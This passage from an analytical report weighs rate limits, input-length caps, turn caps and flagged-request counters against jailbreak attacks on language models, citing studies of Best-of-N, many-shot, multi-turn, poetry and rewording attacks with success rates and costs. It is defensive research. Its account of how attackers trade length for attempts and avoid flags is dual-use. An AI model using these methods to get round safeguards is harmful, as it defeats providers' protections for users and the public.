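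Extending the same curve to fewer attempts suggests that a cap of about 12 attempts per request would hold success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 20%, and a cap of about three would hold it to 10%. Both estimates are rough because the smallest count in the appendix is 50 attempts.

Making the model less random weakens the Best-of-N attack but does not stop it. A setting called temperature controls how freely a model picks among candidate tokens, and at zero the model nearly always picks the most likely one. At that setting, the attack's success rate fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model. The attack still worked because its spelling changes add their own randomness. In tests with 500 attempts at the normal temperature, the altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as the same requests resent unchanged.

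When Hughes and colleagues sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet the variations that had already worked on it again, they got a harmful answer only 46% of the time. Best-of-N therefore doesn't give the attacker a universal jailbreak, and each new question needs its own search. Combining Best-of-N with a long prompt full of examples shortened that search, cutting the attempts needed for 74% success on this model from 6,000 to 274.

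The average success rate also doesn't show which requests a cap protects. In the imaginary test set, the cap of 100 made no difference to the easiest group but cut success on the 0.01% group from 63% to 1%. If a provider has trained its model to resist most strongly on the most dangerous subjects, a cap will lower the attacker's success most on those subjects. Hughes and colleagues found that requests that were hard to get past one model were usually hard to get past the others, but they didn't test whether those requests were also the most dangerous.

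### What the attempts cost

Hughes and colleagues report that 100 attempts on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded about half the time. The appendix gives the exact cost as $8.66, which covers the calls to GPT-4o and to the classifier that grades the answers. The appendix does not state whether this paid for 100 attempts at one request or at each of the 159 requests. An attempt cost about nine cents in the first case and about a twentieth of a cent in the second.

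The cost of 10,000 attempts is $866, exactly a hundred times the cost of 100 attempts, so the calculation apparently doesn't reduce the cost for searches that end early. It also includes grading, which accounted for 95% of the cost on the cheapest models. An attacker who wants a single answer could read the replies instead of paying to have them graded. The calculation leaves out the researchers' labor and any accounts an attacker would lose.

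Later attempts raise the success rate much less than early ones. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first $13.52 of attempts achieved a 41% success rate, and raising that to 78% cost another $1,339. An attacker with a long list of questions might do better to spend the money on new questions than on ones that have already failed, but an attacker who needs one particular answer doesn't have that choice.

### A lifetime cap and a rate limit

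So far the limit has been a lifetime cap, which means that an attacker who has used up 100 attempts is finished. A rate limit only controls how many attempts fit into a day. If a provider allowed 100 a day, an attacker with one account and one request would progress along the Claude 3.5 Sonnet curve like this:

| Day | Total attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 41% |
| 5 | 500 | 57% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 63% |
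| 72 | 7,200 | 77% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 78% |

An attacker who is willing to wait still reaches the same 78% success rate. At 100 attempts a day per account, ten thousand attempts take 100 days with one account and one day with 100 accounts, so the delay depends on how easily the attacker can get more accounts, which a later section covers. The delay also grows with the number of questions, because each one needs a separate search.

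Suppose the provider uses the delay to update its safeguards every 30 days. The attacker gets 3,000 attempts before the first update and, by the fitted curve, has about a 71% chance of success. Updating every week allows 700 attempts and lowers that chance to about 60%. Since most of the success comes early, the provider has to respond within days to prevent much of it.

Each Best-of-N attempt is independent of the others, so the attacker loses no progress if the provider blocks the variations already tried. An update helps against this attack only if it lowers the chance that future attempts succeed. An attacker who has spent two weeks refining one prompt would lose more if an update blocked it.

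Lifetime caps are hard to impose on paying customers, who expect to keep using the service. The closest practical equivalent is a velocity counter that permanently bans an account after too many flagged attempts, but it doesn't count attempts that go unflagged, and it restarts at zero with each new account.

### Whether the curve keeps its shape

A provider choosing a limit would like to predict an attacker's success at 10,000 attempts without running that many on every request. Hughes and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. Their predictions were too low for the models that were easiest to break.

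Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made do with 100 attempts. They assume that the chances of success on different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between zero and one, and estimate its shape from the 100 attempts. If S(n) is the measured success after n attempts, the prediction for a larger number N is

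S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

where α is one of the two numbers that describe the distribution. It does the same job as b. Predictions for 1,000 attempts missed by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which takes each request's success rate in the first 100 attempts at face value, missed by 12.04. It goes wrong because a request that fails 100 times in a row looks impossible, when it may merely be hard.

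In the same study, random text changes succeeded on 93% of requests to GPT-4.1 mini within 1,000 attempts. A model trained to write jailbreaks did better on the first attempt but fell behind by the fifteenth and reached 75% at 1,000. The number of attempts a provider allows can therefore change which method works better for an attacker.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found two patterns. When they simply resampled a model's answers, or used a strong attack on a strong model, the failure rate fell slowly, as a power law. When they used a strong attack on a weaker model, an exponential term took over:

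failure rate ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

Here k is the number of attempts, and C, ν and μ are constants for a given attack and model. The proposed explanation is that a strong attack gives even the hardest request some minimum chance of success, so none remain nearly impossible. With μ = 0.01, the exponential term alone multiplies the failure rate by 0.90 after 10 attempts, by 0.37 after 100 and by 0.00005 after 1,000. A cap of 10 would therefore preserve most of the model's resistance to such an attack, and a cap of 1,000 almost none.

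In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) doubts both the fixed power law and the switch to an exponential. In tests on small open models, the exponent kept rising, from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. Biroli attributes the exponential part to small test sets. Once an attacker has broken nearly all of 400 requests, the average failure rate depends on the hardest one, and the attacker's failure rate on any single request falls exponentially with more attempts. A larger set would contain harder requests and postpone the switch.

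If Biroli is right, a straight-line forecast from 100 attempts understates what an attacker can do with 10,000, and a loose limit protects less than the forecast suggests. The older results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show little sign of this. In the formula that Hughes and colleagues used, b barely changes, from 0.28 between 100 and 1,000 attempts to 0.27 between 1,000 and 10,000. Biroli's models had at most 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments also added noise directly to the model's internal representation of the text, which a customer of a hosted model can't do.

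Every figure in this field depends on how accurately the answers are graded. In Biroli's blind human review of answers from one model, only 14% of those that one automated grader had marked as jailbreaks were actually harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench grader. More attempts give a lenient grader more chances to mark a harmless answer as a jailbreak, and one such mistake is enough to record the request as broken. Hughes and colleagues guarded against this by reading the flagged answers, but many later studies rely on automated graders alone.

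### Counting computation as well as attempts

One attempt can take far more work to prepare than another. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, therefore measured attacks by the arithmetic operations that the target, the attacker's own software and the grader perform. They tested three methods on open models with at most 8 billion parameters and allowed ten steps per request. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

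| Method | Success after 10 steps | Trillions of operations to reach 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 94% | 23 |
| Rewriting by a second model | 97% | 39 |
| GCG, which uses the target's internal gradients | 73% | 400 |

Counting steps makes these methods look equally demanding, although GCG needs about 17 times as much computation as the templates and succeeds less often. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should try to raise the minimum computation needed for a successful attack, but the results suggest that this minimum is hard to raise. Going from a model with half a billion parameters to one with 7 billion multiplied the computation needed by 20 for GCG but by only 2.8 for the templates. Extra safety training on another model raised the minimum by about 16%.

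The attacks also take too little computation to deter anyone. A GCG run over 200 requests took between three and ten hours on one graphics card, or roughly one to three minutes per request. The other two methods took between 9 and 18 seconds. Larger models would need more computation.

In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) measure attacks on hosted models by counting calls to the target. They reject computation as the unit because outsiders can't measure how much a closed model uses, whereas calls are easy to observe and are what providers restrict. Calls are also the more useful unit for judging a rate limit, since the limit doesn't restrict preparation that attackers do without calling the target.

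Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, likewise count calls, because each one gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. Their score deducts points from a success according to how much of the allowed budget it used:

score = 1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²

K is the number of extra calls after the first, and N is the maximum. A method that succeeded on 60% of requests to Zephyr, a small open model, fell to 48% after the deduction. But the researchers chose the 0.2 without basing it on detection data. A success that uses the whole budget still keeps 80% of its value, whereas an attacker gets nothing if the provider closes the account one call before the answer.

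### Attacks that need few attempts

A cap designed around Best-of-N would miss attacks that succeed in far fewer calls. He et al. compared 11 methods on five models, allowing each at most 100 calls per request. On average, Best-of-N succeeded on 81% of requests and used 42.5 calls, while the most efficient method succeeded on 99% and used 3.9. An automated grader judged these results, so the percentages may be too high, but it judged both methods the same way.

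How much a cap lowers an attacker's success depends on the attack method. On GPT-4o, lowering the cap from 10,000 calls to 100 removed 44% of Best-of-N's success. But the most efficient method from He and colleagues reached 98.5% on the same model with 100 calls, compared with 89% for Best-of-N with 10,000. The comparison is loose because the two teams used somewhat different requests and different graders. Still, an attacker who knew both methods could switch to the more efficient one and would probably lose nothing under the lower cap. A provider should therefore judge a limit by the best result that any known method achieves within it.

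On newer models the gap between methods is wider. He and colleagues allowed 20 calls per request on three models from 2025 and early 2026, and included an attack of their own that has a small language model reword each request:

| Model | Best-of-N | He and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 46% |

Developers seem to have made progress against random misspellings. On the fitted curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Best-of-N's success rate is about 25% after 20 attempts, roughly twice its rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the requests and grading again differed. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) report in the conference version of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that the method also works on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, so reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the newer models' resistance.

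The rewording attack averaged 7.2 calls per request on GPT-5, counting each failed search as 20 calls. The successful searches therefore averaged about five calls. The same calculation gives an average of between four and five calls for Gemini 3.1 Pro and between seven and eight for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A cap of ten calls would still have let most of the successful searches finish on GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

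Ordinary rate limits don't affect searches this short. A customer editing a report can send 20 messages in an afternoon. The invented provider in the first section, whose bucket held 20 permits, would have let all 20 calls through in a single burst, and Anthropic's limits are much higher. A provider can't set a general limit below 20 requests a day and keep its customers, so the headroom is less than one.

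Attacks succeed less often against some current models. Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, allowed ten queries per request, and the best of their four methods succeeded on 78% of requests to GPT-4.1 mini, 66% to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 19% to Claude Haiku 5.5. The other three methods succeeded on between 2% and 15% of requests to Claude Haiku 5.5. All three models are small and inexpensive.

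A success rate of 19% after ten queries leaves plenty of room for further attempts to raise it. If it rose from there as it did on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it would reach about 42% after 100 queries and 63% after 1,000. These projections are unreliable because the earlier curve comes from a different model and method, but they illustrate why attempt limits are more useful on models that are already hard to break, as the Gemini 1.5 results also suggested. If a model can be broken after five calls, a provider could set a low enough limit only on suspicious requests, because most ordinary customers send few or none.

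## Whether attackers need long inputs

Some attacks succeed within a few attempts because each attempt contains a lot of text. A length cap blocks these attacks even if the attacker rarely sends requests. Its value depends on whether successful attacks need long inputs, and on whether attackers facing a cap can find shorter inputs that work as well.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

The best-known attack that needs a long input is many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested on Claude 2.0, GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). The attacker writes a long, made-up dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, and puts the real question at the end. Language models pick up patterns from the text in their input, an ability called in-context learning. For instance, a model given a list of English words with their French translations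 will translate the next word. Similarly, a long run of answered questions makes a refusal less likely.

With five examples, the attack on Claude 2.0 didn't work. With 256 it worked consistently, and the share of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. Examples from a varied mix of other subjects worked about as well as examples on the subject of the real question, but examples from a single unrelated subject failed. An attacker who knows too little about a subject like weapons to write examples on it can therefore write them about a mix of other subjects.

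Anil and colleagues found that the effect follows a power law:

−log P = C × n^(−α) + K

In this equation, n is the number of examples and P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, with the left side averaged over many questions. C reflects the model's initial resistance, and α reflects how quickly more examples reduce it. A positive K would keep P below a ceiling however long the prompt became. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a higher α, so fewer examples were enough to overcome their resistance. The same kind of curve describes how models improve at harmless tasks, such as trivia, when they see more examples. Trying to remove the weakness might therefore damage a model's ability to learn from examples.

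The table uses invented values of 0.5 for α, zero for K, and either 16 or 32 for C. It also uses an assumed length of about 270 tokens per example, roughly 70,000 divided by 256.

| Examples | Approximate tokens | Probability if C = 16 | Probability if C = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,100 | 0.03% | under 0.001% |
| 16 | 4,400 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 64 | 17,500 | 14% | 1.8% |
| 256 | 70,000 | 37% | 14% |
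| 1,024 | 280,000 | 61% | 37% |

If C is 16, a cap of 17,500 tokens limits the attacker to a 14% chance of success per attempt, and a cap of 4,400 limits them to less than 2%. Waiting doesn't help the attacker as it does with a rate limit, because it doesn't make room for more examples.

### Why Anthropic preferred other defenses

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary of the research for general readers, calls limiting the context window the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but the company wanted a solution that let users keep the benefits of longer inputs. Context windows held around 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and some held a million or more by April 2024. A provider that wanted to keep the invented model below 2% would have to give up almost all of that growth.

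The researchers tried fine-tuning instead, training a finished model further on selected examples. They trained a model on many-shot attacks of up to ten examples, paired with harmless responses, and then tested it on attacks with up to 30. The training raised C but left α almost unchanged. In the table, doubling C means the attacker needs 64 examples to do what 16 did before, so an attacker with no length limit can compensate by writing a prompt four times as long.

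An attacker under a length cap can't keep adding examples to overcome the training, so the cap and the training work better together than either does alone. With a cap of 17,500 tokens, doubling C cuts the attacker's chance of success from 14% to 1.8%. Anil and colleagues accept that this kind of training might be enough for a model with a bounded context window, but they worry that an attacker can add a second technique that lowers C again. When they combined many-shot jailbreaking with a short instruction that set the model's helpfulness against its safety training, the probability of a harmful answer rose at every length they tested. If such an instruction halved C in the invented example, it would cancel the effect of the training, and the attacker would again need 16 examples.

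The researchers had more success by changing the prompt before the model read it. On requests involving deception, an attack with 205 examples succeeded 61% of the time. Putting a few examples of refusals before the prompt reduced that only to 54%, but adding written warnings before and after it reduced it to 2%. If the warnings keep working, they are a much better defense than a cap, because customers can still send long documents. But the researchers left the effect on ordinary answers to future work, and they did not test an attack rewritten to get around the warnings. Prompt Sandwiching, which also adds text to the prompt, later failed against adaptive attackers, although that test involved prompt injection.

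### Defenses since 2024

Later work is more encouraging about fine-tuning. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 4,000 conversations, including attacks with 8 to 65 examples. They also assumed that the provider would strip out the hidden markers that show a model who is speaking, forcing attackers to invent substitutes. On three of their four test sets, fine-tuning and stripping together removed the attacker's gain from adding examples. This contradicts the finding that fine-tuning changes only C, perhaps because their training attacks were longer.

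On the remaining test set, extra examples still helped the attacker. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, about four times the window they used. Good training therefore allows a higher length cap. A provider with such a model could set its cap at 30,000 tokens instead of 4,000 and still block the attack, though the estimate comes from one small model and extrapolates well beyond the data.

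*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that requires no training. It adds one fixed example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after the user's input. On Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the success rate of a 32-example attack from 63.5% to 4.2%, and it remained effective against attacks with as many as 256 examples. It added about a twentieth of a second to the response time and hardly changed scores on ordinary tasks. Placing the same example at the beginning of the prompt reduced the success rate only to 58%.

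Even without the added example, the attack did poorly on larger models. It succeeded on about 10% of requests to GPT-4o and to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on 12.1% of requests to DeepSeek-V3 with 256 examples. A provider that introduced a length cap in 2026 to stop many-shot jailbreaking would give up long inputs to block an attack that less restrictive measures had already weakened.

### Long prompts full of harmless text

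The case for a cap extends beyond fake dialogues. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that length mattered more than content when they attacked open Llama and Qwen models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Harmless questions and answers often worked as well as harmful ones, as did one example repeated hundreds of times and even meaningless Latin placeholder text.

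Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, reached a similar conclusion with a different attack. They put a harmful request at the beginning of a long, harmless text on a related subject. This raised the success rate from 23.7% to 58.8% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 23.7% to 42.5% on Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 23% to 29% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. On Mistral 7B it fell slightly, from 58% to 54.5%, because the model refused less often but also did the harmful tasks less well. Unrelated filler had much less effect than related text, which doesn't fit easily with Kim and colleagues' result with dummy Latin. They opened most of their prompts with an instruction designed to weaken refusals, which may explain the difference.

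A filter that looks for harmful examples won't find any in this kind of prompt, but a length cap would reject the prompt whatever it contains. Long inputs can also defeat the safety classifier. *LongGuard* (2026), which tests ways to repair classifiers without retraining them, reports that many-shot prompts hijacked one classifier so that 88.1% of its outputs were not valid verdicts. A provider might therefore want to limit inputs to the length its classifier can handle, even if the main model can handle more.

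A cap that removes the longest prompts may still let shorter attacks through. When Kim and colleagues used an instruction designed to weaken refusals, attacks succeeded more often at around 512 to 1,024 tokens, less often as the prompts grew longer, and more often again near the maximum length. An 8,000-token cap would prevent the second rise but not the first. A cap low enough to prevent the first, at about 500 tokens, would also stop customers from asking about a two-page letter.

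Shah and colleagues found a remedy that burdens users less. Their attack was much less effective when the harmful request came at the end of the text instead of the beginning. They suggest that services for reading long documents should always place the user's question last. This is easy when the question and the document are entered in separate fields, but harder when the customer pastes them in together.

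### Trading length for more attempts

An attacker limited to short prompts can send more of them. In the invented example, a cap of 16 examples leaves each attempt with a 1.8% chance of succeeding. If the attempts are independent, 100 of them give an 84% chance of at least one success. Unless something also limits the number of attempts, the cap makes the attack longer but not much less likely to work.

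Hughes and colleagues measured this trade-off on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by adding 100 examples of answered harmful questions to the random misspellings in their Best-of-N method. The examples alone succeeded on only 6.3% of requests, but the combination cut the attempts needed for 74% success from 6,000 to a few hundred. The paper's introduction reports 274 attempts and a 28-fold improvement, but 6,000 divided by 274 is about 22. An appendix reports 218 attempts, which is probably the correct figure because it matches the 28-fold improvement.

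At 100 attempts a day, 218 attempts take a little over two days and 6,000 take 60. A length cap that blocked the examples would therefore add about two months to the attack, provided that the rate limit held and the attacker had no other way to save attempts. The delay depends on having both limits, because without the rate limit an attacker could send 6,000 short requests in an afternoon.

On the other models in the study, attackers could use short inputs instead. Hughes and colleagues had a second language model write an introductory passage to go in front of each request, and one that they print is only about a hundred words long. Such passages cut the attempts needed to match the original result from 6,000 to 149 on GPT-4o and to 71 on Gemini 1.5 Flash. A length cap wouldn't have interfered with them. The method produced no working passage for the Claude models, so the researchers used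 the long examples there. The 60-day delay therefore depends on a weakness in one method for writing short passages, and a better method could remove the delay.

Whether a rate limit counts requests or tokens also affects which kind of prompt an attacker prefers. If the 100 examples in each prompt averaged 270 tokens, the 218 long attempts used about 6 million input tokens, while 6,000 short requests of 100 tokens each would use only 600,000. An attacker would therefore do better with long prompts under a request limit and with short ones under a token limit. Anthropic enforces both limits, so an attacker on its service would have to work out which one they would reach first.

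Shah and colleagues calculated the best trade for an attacker who can use a fixed number of tokens, B. If the request takes 100 tokens and the filler takes L, the attacker gets

N = B / (100 + L)

attempts. They ran each test request 100 times to estimate its chance of success, and then used the formula for independent attempts to predict the result for each combination of N and L. Some filler was always better than none:

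| Token budget | Attempts with no filler | Best length of filler | Attempts at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 tokens | 9 |
| 50,000 | 500 | 10,000 tokens | 5 |

Here the longer prompts reduce both the tokens and the attempts needed, whereas for Claude 3.5 Sonnet they were estimated to use about ten times as many tokens. The filler is much shorter than 100 examples, and the models in this study were easier to break to begin with. A cap that left room for only 1,000 tokens of filler wouldn't affect the attacker with the smaller budget. The attacker with the larger budget would do somewhat less well and would have to make about 45 attempts instead of five, which is still a normal number of requests for one day.

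### Attacks that fit in a short prompt

Some models' context windows are small enough to act as length caps, and researchers who attack these models have had to adapt. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) describes an attack whose prompt is too long for Vicuna 13B, an older open model with a 4,000-token window. The researchers tested whether they could shorten the prompt by simplifying its explanations, examples and summary. On Qwen2.5 7B, they cut the long part of the prompt from 9,569 tokens to 4,233. Success on 50 harmful requests stayed at 100% according to one automated grader and between 96% and 98% according to another.

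An 8,000-token cap would have blocked the original prompt but not the shortened one. This is only one attack on one small model, and the attack might have needed the removed text to work on a more resistant model. Still, the researchers cut more than half of the prompt with almost no loss of effectiveness, so the original length is a poor guide to the length the attack requires.

Other attacks are short from the start. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful requests as verse and sent each one once, with no follow-up, to 25 models from nine companies. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Twenty hand-written poems succeeded 62% of the time on average, and more than 90% of the time on some companies' models. A harmless sample poem, included to show the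 format, has fewer than 50 words.

Twenty favorite poems by a skilled writer are a demanding test, so the researchers also had a language model turn 1,200 standard harmful requests into verse. These succeeded about 43% of the time. The paper's abstract gives a success rate up to 18 times that of the same requests in prose, but its introduction gives up to three times. The grading counted a reply as unsafe if the model went along with a harmful request, even if the reply contained no usable instructions, so the rate of useful answers is probably lower than 43%. It would have to be far lower before a length cap looked like a serious obstacle.

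A request written in verse takes one attempt and a few dozen tokens, so neither a length cap nor a rate limit affects it.

In 2024, Anil and colleagues concluded that ordinary safety training was already enough to deal with few-shot jailbreaking, the short version of the many-shot attack, and that the attack became a problem only with long prompts. A length cap forces an attacker who knows only this method back to a version that no longer works, but it doesn't stop attackers who know a different short method.

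*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) studies attacks that, like GCG, add a specially chosen string of tokens to the end of a request. In adversarial training, a developer trains the model to refuse such attacks. The paper proves, for a simplified type of model, that training on strings of length proportional to √M is enough to defend against strings of length M. If the constant of proportionality were 1, training on 20-token strings would protect against strings of up to 400 tokens.

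The predicted weakness grows with the ratio

√(length of the attacker's string) / (length of the training strings)

Doubling the length of the training strings halves this ratio, and the attacker then needs a string four times as long to restore it. In experiments on real language models, attack success rose and fell with the ratio. So a developer who trains a model well against short strings gets much of the protection against longer ones without limiting anyone's input. Without that training, a short string is enough for the attack, so a length cap adds little in either case. But the result covers only this type of attack. In many-shot jailbreaking, Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with ten examples, and adding more examples still helped the attacker.

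### Caps on turns

A provider can also limit the length of a conversation. The best-known case is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which opened to early users in February 2023. In some very long conversations, its replies became hostile or, in a two-hour exchange that *The New York Times* published, declared love for a reporter. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model. On February 17 it set a limit of five turns (one question and one reply each) per conversation and 50 per day.

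Microsoft said that the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But many users asked for longer chats, and four days later Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 per day. By June it allowed 30 turns per conversation. The share of conversations that exceed a cap evidently doesn't show how much the cap will bother the people it affects.

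The episode is weak evidence about attackers. Microsoft was mainly trying to prevent strange behavior in long conversations, and most users had no reason to get around the cap. Anyone who wanted to could click a button to start a new conversation, and the original limits allowed ten full-length conversations a day.

There is nevertheless good reason to worry about long conversations. Besides many-shot prompts, Chen and colleagues tested two attacks that spread a request over several turns. Crescendo begins with harmless questions and moves gradually toward the forbidden subject. X-Teaming uses language models to plan the conversation and adjust it to the replies. These are the success rates without the added refusal example, with ranges covering two collections of harmful requests:

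| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Many-shot, 32 examples | about 10% | about 10% |
| Crescendo | 46% to 100% | 57% to 89% |
| X-Teaming | 89% to 96% | 36% to 96% |

On these two models, a series of turns was far more dangerous than a long list of examples. A cap on turns could therefore stop more attacks than a cap on tokens, but only if it is lower than the number of turns the attacker needs. An attacker who reaches the cap can start a new conversation with a condensed version of the old one, or split the task into requests that each look innocent.

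Turn caps are even easier to avoid through a programming interface, where the customer's software often resends the whole conversation with each new message and the customer can write both sides of it. Many-shot jailbreaking depends on this. An invented dialogue of 256 question-and-answer pairs reaches the server as a single request, so a cap that counts requests in a conversation would record one turn. Anil and colleagues note that users can't insert such a history on the ChatGPT and Claude chat pages. A turn cap therefore restricts attackers on a chat page, but on a programming interface the provider has to count tokens.

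Customers also increasingly use models as agents, which carry out long tasks step by step, reading the results as they go. Shah and colleagues report from early experiments that OpenAI's o3 refused a harmful task when asked directly, but was more likely to comply when the same request was part of a long series of steps. A cap of five or even 30 turns would prevent that, but would also cut off many legitimate tasks. The refusal example that Chen and colleagues add to each prompt cut the success rate of both multi-turn attacks to 0% on all four models in their main tests, without limiting the conversation. That result needs testing against attackers who know about the example, but a provider could try this defense before imposing a cap that its customers would notice.

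## Whether counting flagged requests stops a search

A rate limit treats alike a customer and an attacker who send the same number of messages. But nearly all of the customer's messages get an answer, while most of the attacker's fail, and a provider with a safety classifier can see many of those failures. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) calls a series of near-identical refused requests a strong indicator that someone is working toward a jailbreak.

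Operators can set a much lower limit with a velocity counter that counts only flagged requests than with a rate limit on all requests, because most customers would never notice a limit of five flagged requests a day.

### What each flag costs the attacker

Let A be the price of a new account and k the number of flags after which the provider closes it. Each flag then costs A/k. If the attacker sends N requests and the classifier flags a share f of them, the attacker draws fN flags and uses up fN/k accounts. With a base cost of c per request, the two-term formula from the first section becomes

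cost = N × c + f × N × A / k

For example, take a search of 1,000 requests at two cents each, of which the classifier flags 40%, and let a new account cost $15. All these values are invented. The requests cost $20 whatever the provider does, and the 400 flags cost an amount that depends on k:

| Flags before closure (k) | Accounts used up | Total cost | Chance that any one account succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
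| 1 | 400 | $6,020 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 80 | $1,220 | 1.2% |
| 20 | 20 | $320 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 4 | $80 | 22% |

The last column assumes that each request has an independent chance p of 0.1% of being a working jailbreak, so that a search takes 1,000 requests on average. Requests that fail without a flag change nothing. Of the requests that do matter, a share f/(f + p) are flags, and the account fails if the first k are all flags. Its chance of success is therefore

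1 − (f / (f + p))^k

With k at 5 and f at 40%, an account lasts for about 12 requests.

The counter does much less against a short search. The rewording attack that He and colleagues tried on GPT-5 needed about five calls when it succeeded. Even if the provider had flagged every failed call, an attacker who succeeded on the fifth would have drawn only four flags, one too few to lose the account at k = 5.

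### How many flags a search draws

The best measurements of f come from image classifiers. Debenedetti and colleagues ran five attack methods against a classifier and found that it flagged between 50% and 84% of their queries. The method that needed the fewest queries used 328, and the classifier flagged 244 of them. These attacks probe the border between images that the classifier allows and images that it flags, so we would expect it to flag about half the probes. Attacks on language models don't all work this way, so the share of flagged queries could be higher or lower.

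The researchers then redesigned the attacks to draw fewer flags, and cut the number by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but some of the redesigned attacks sent 350 to 1,420 times as many harmless queries. Whether this saves the attacker money depends on how much a flag costs relative to an ordinary query. For the version with the largest increase in queries, the paper's figures imply that the attacker's total cost would nearly double if a flag cost 1,000 times as much as an ordinary query, and would fall by about a quarter if it cost 10,000 times as much. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that the true ratio lies in that range.

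Against a commercial nudity detector, the original attack took 225 queries and drew 172 flags, while the redesigned one took 311 queries and drew 79. Meta's rules at the time restricted an account for a day after seven violations. If the attacker abandons each account after seven flags, the original attack needs 25 accounts and the redesigned one needs 12. A patient attacker could use fewer by waiting out the restrictions.

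*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that automated attacks on deployed classifiers set off many flags. It recommends monitoring across requests as well as checking each one.

People who search by hand also draw flags. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) studied an online game from the security company Lakera in which players try to talk a language model into revealing a password. They collected about 280,000 prompts from 15,000 players in late 2024. They took the games won with a prompt that none of three defenses flagged, and ran every earlier prompt from those games through the same defenses. Closing the session after three flags would have stopped 75% of these wins.

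That result is the most direct evidence that a counter can catch a search that a classifier alone would miss, but it probably overstates how well the counter would work against a careful attacker. The players lost nothing when a defense flagged them and didn't know that anyone would count the flags, so they had no reason to avoid them. The 75% figure also holds only if the attack ends when the session closes, and a player could have started another session.

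### What a provider can do with the count

Closing the account is the harshest response. A provider could instead slow an account a little more after each flag. This would hardly inconvenience a customer flagged once by mistake, but it would greatly lengthen a search that draws hundreds of flags. The provider could also use the count to choose which accounts its staff review, and they would see the whole history, including unflagged requests. In the invented day in the first section, the provider suspended the account 15 minutes after a jailbreak had worked, but anyone who then opened the log would have found the successful wording.

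The provider can use that wording to retrain its classifier. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a provider could learn from one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, and the researchers trained an input classifier on these and ordinary requests. Averaged over three models, attacks that used the same strategies succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Attacks that used a new variant, such as Morse code where the example had used a different cipher, succeeded less than 1/15 as often. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

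When the classifier trained only on the observed examples, attacks of both kinds still succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% when it had all the imitations. A jailbreak that took weeks to find could therefore lose most of its effectiveness soon after a reviewer sees it, as could many similar jailbreaks. These results are from 2024, and the attackers in the test did not probe the retrained classifier for gaps.

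According to Peng and colleagues, retraining a classifier works outside the laboratory only if the provider notices the jailbreak and deploys the new classifier quickly, and if no single failure can be catastrophic. Retraining works against an attacker who needs a jailbroken model's help for months, but does nothing about an answer that the model has already given.

Classifiers also need retraining because attacks change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collects jailbreaks and ordinary requests that people wrote between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. So f falls as a velocity counter's classifier ages, which lowers the cost of an attack. Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, cut misses from 4% to 0.3%, with one harmless request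 in 1,000 wrongly flagged.

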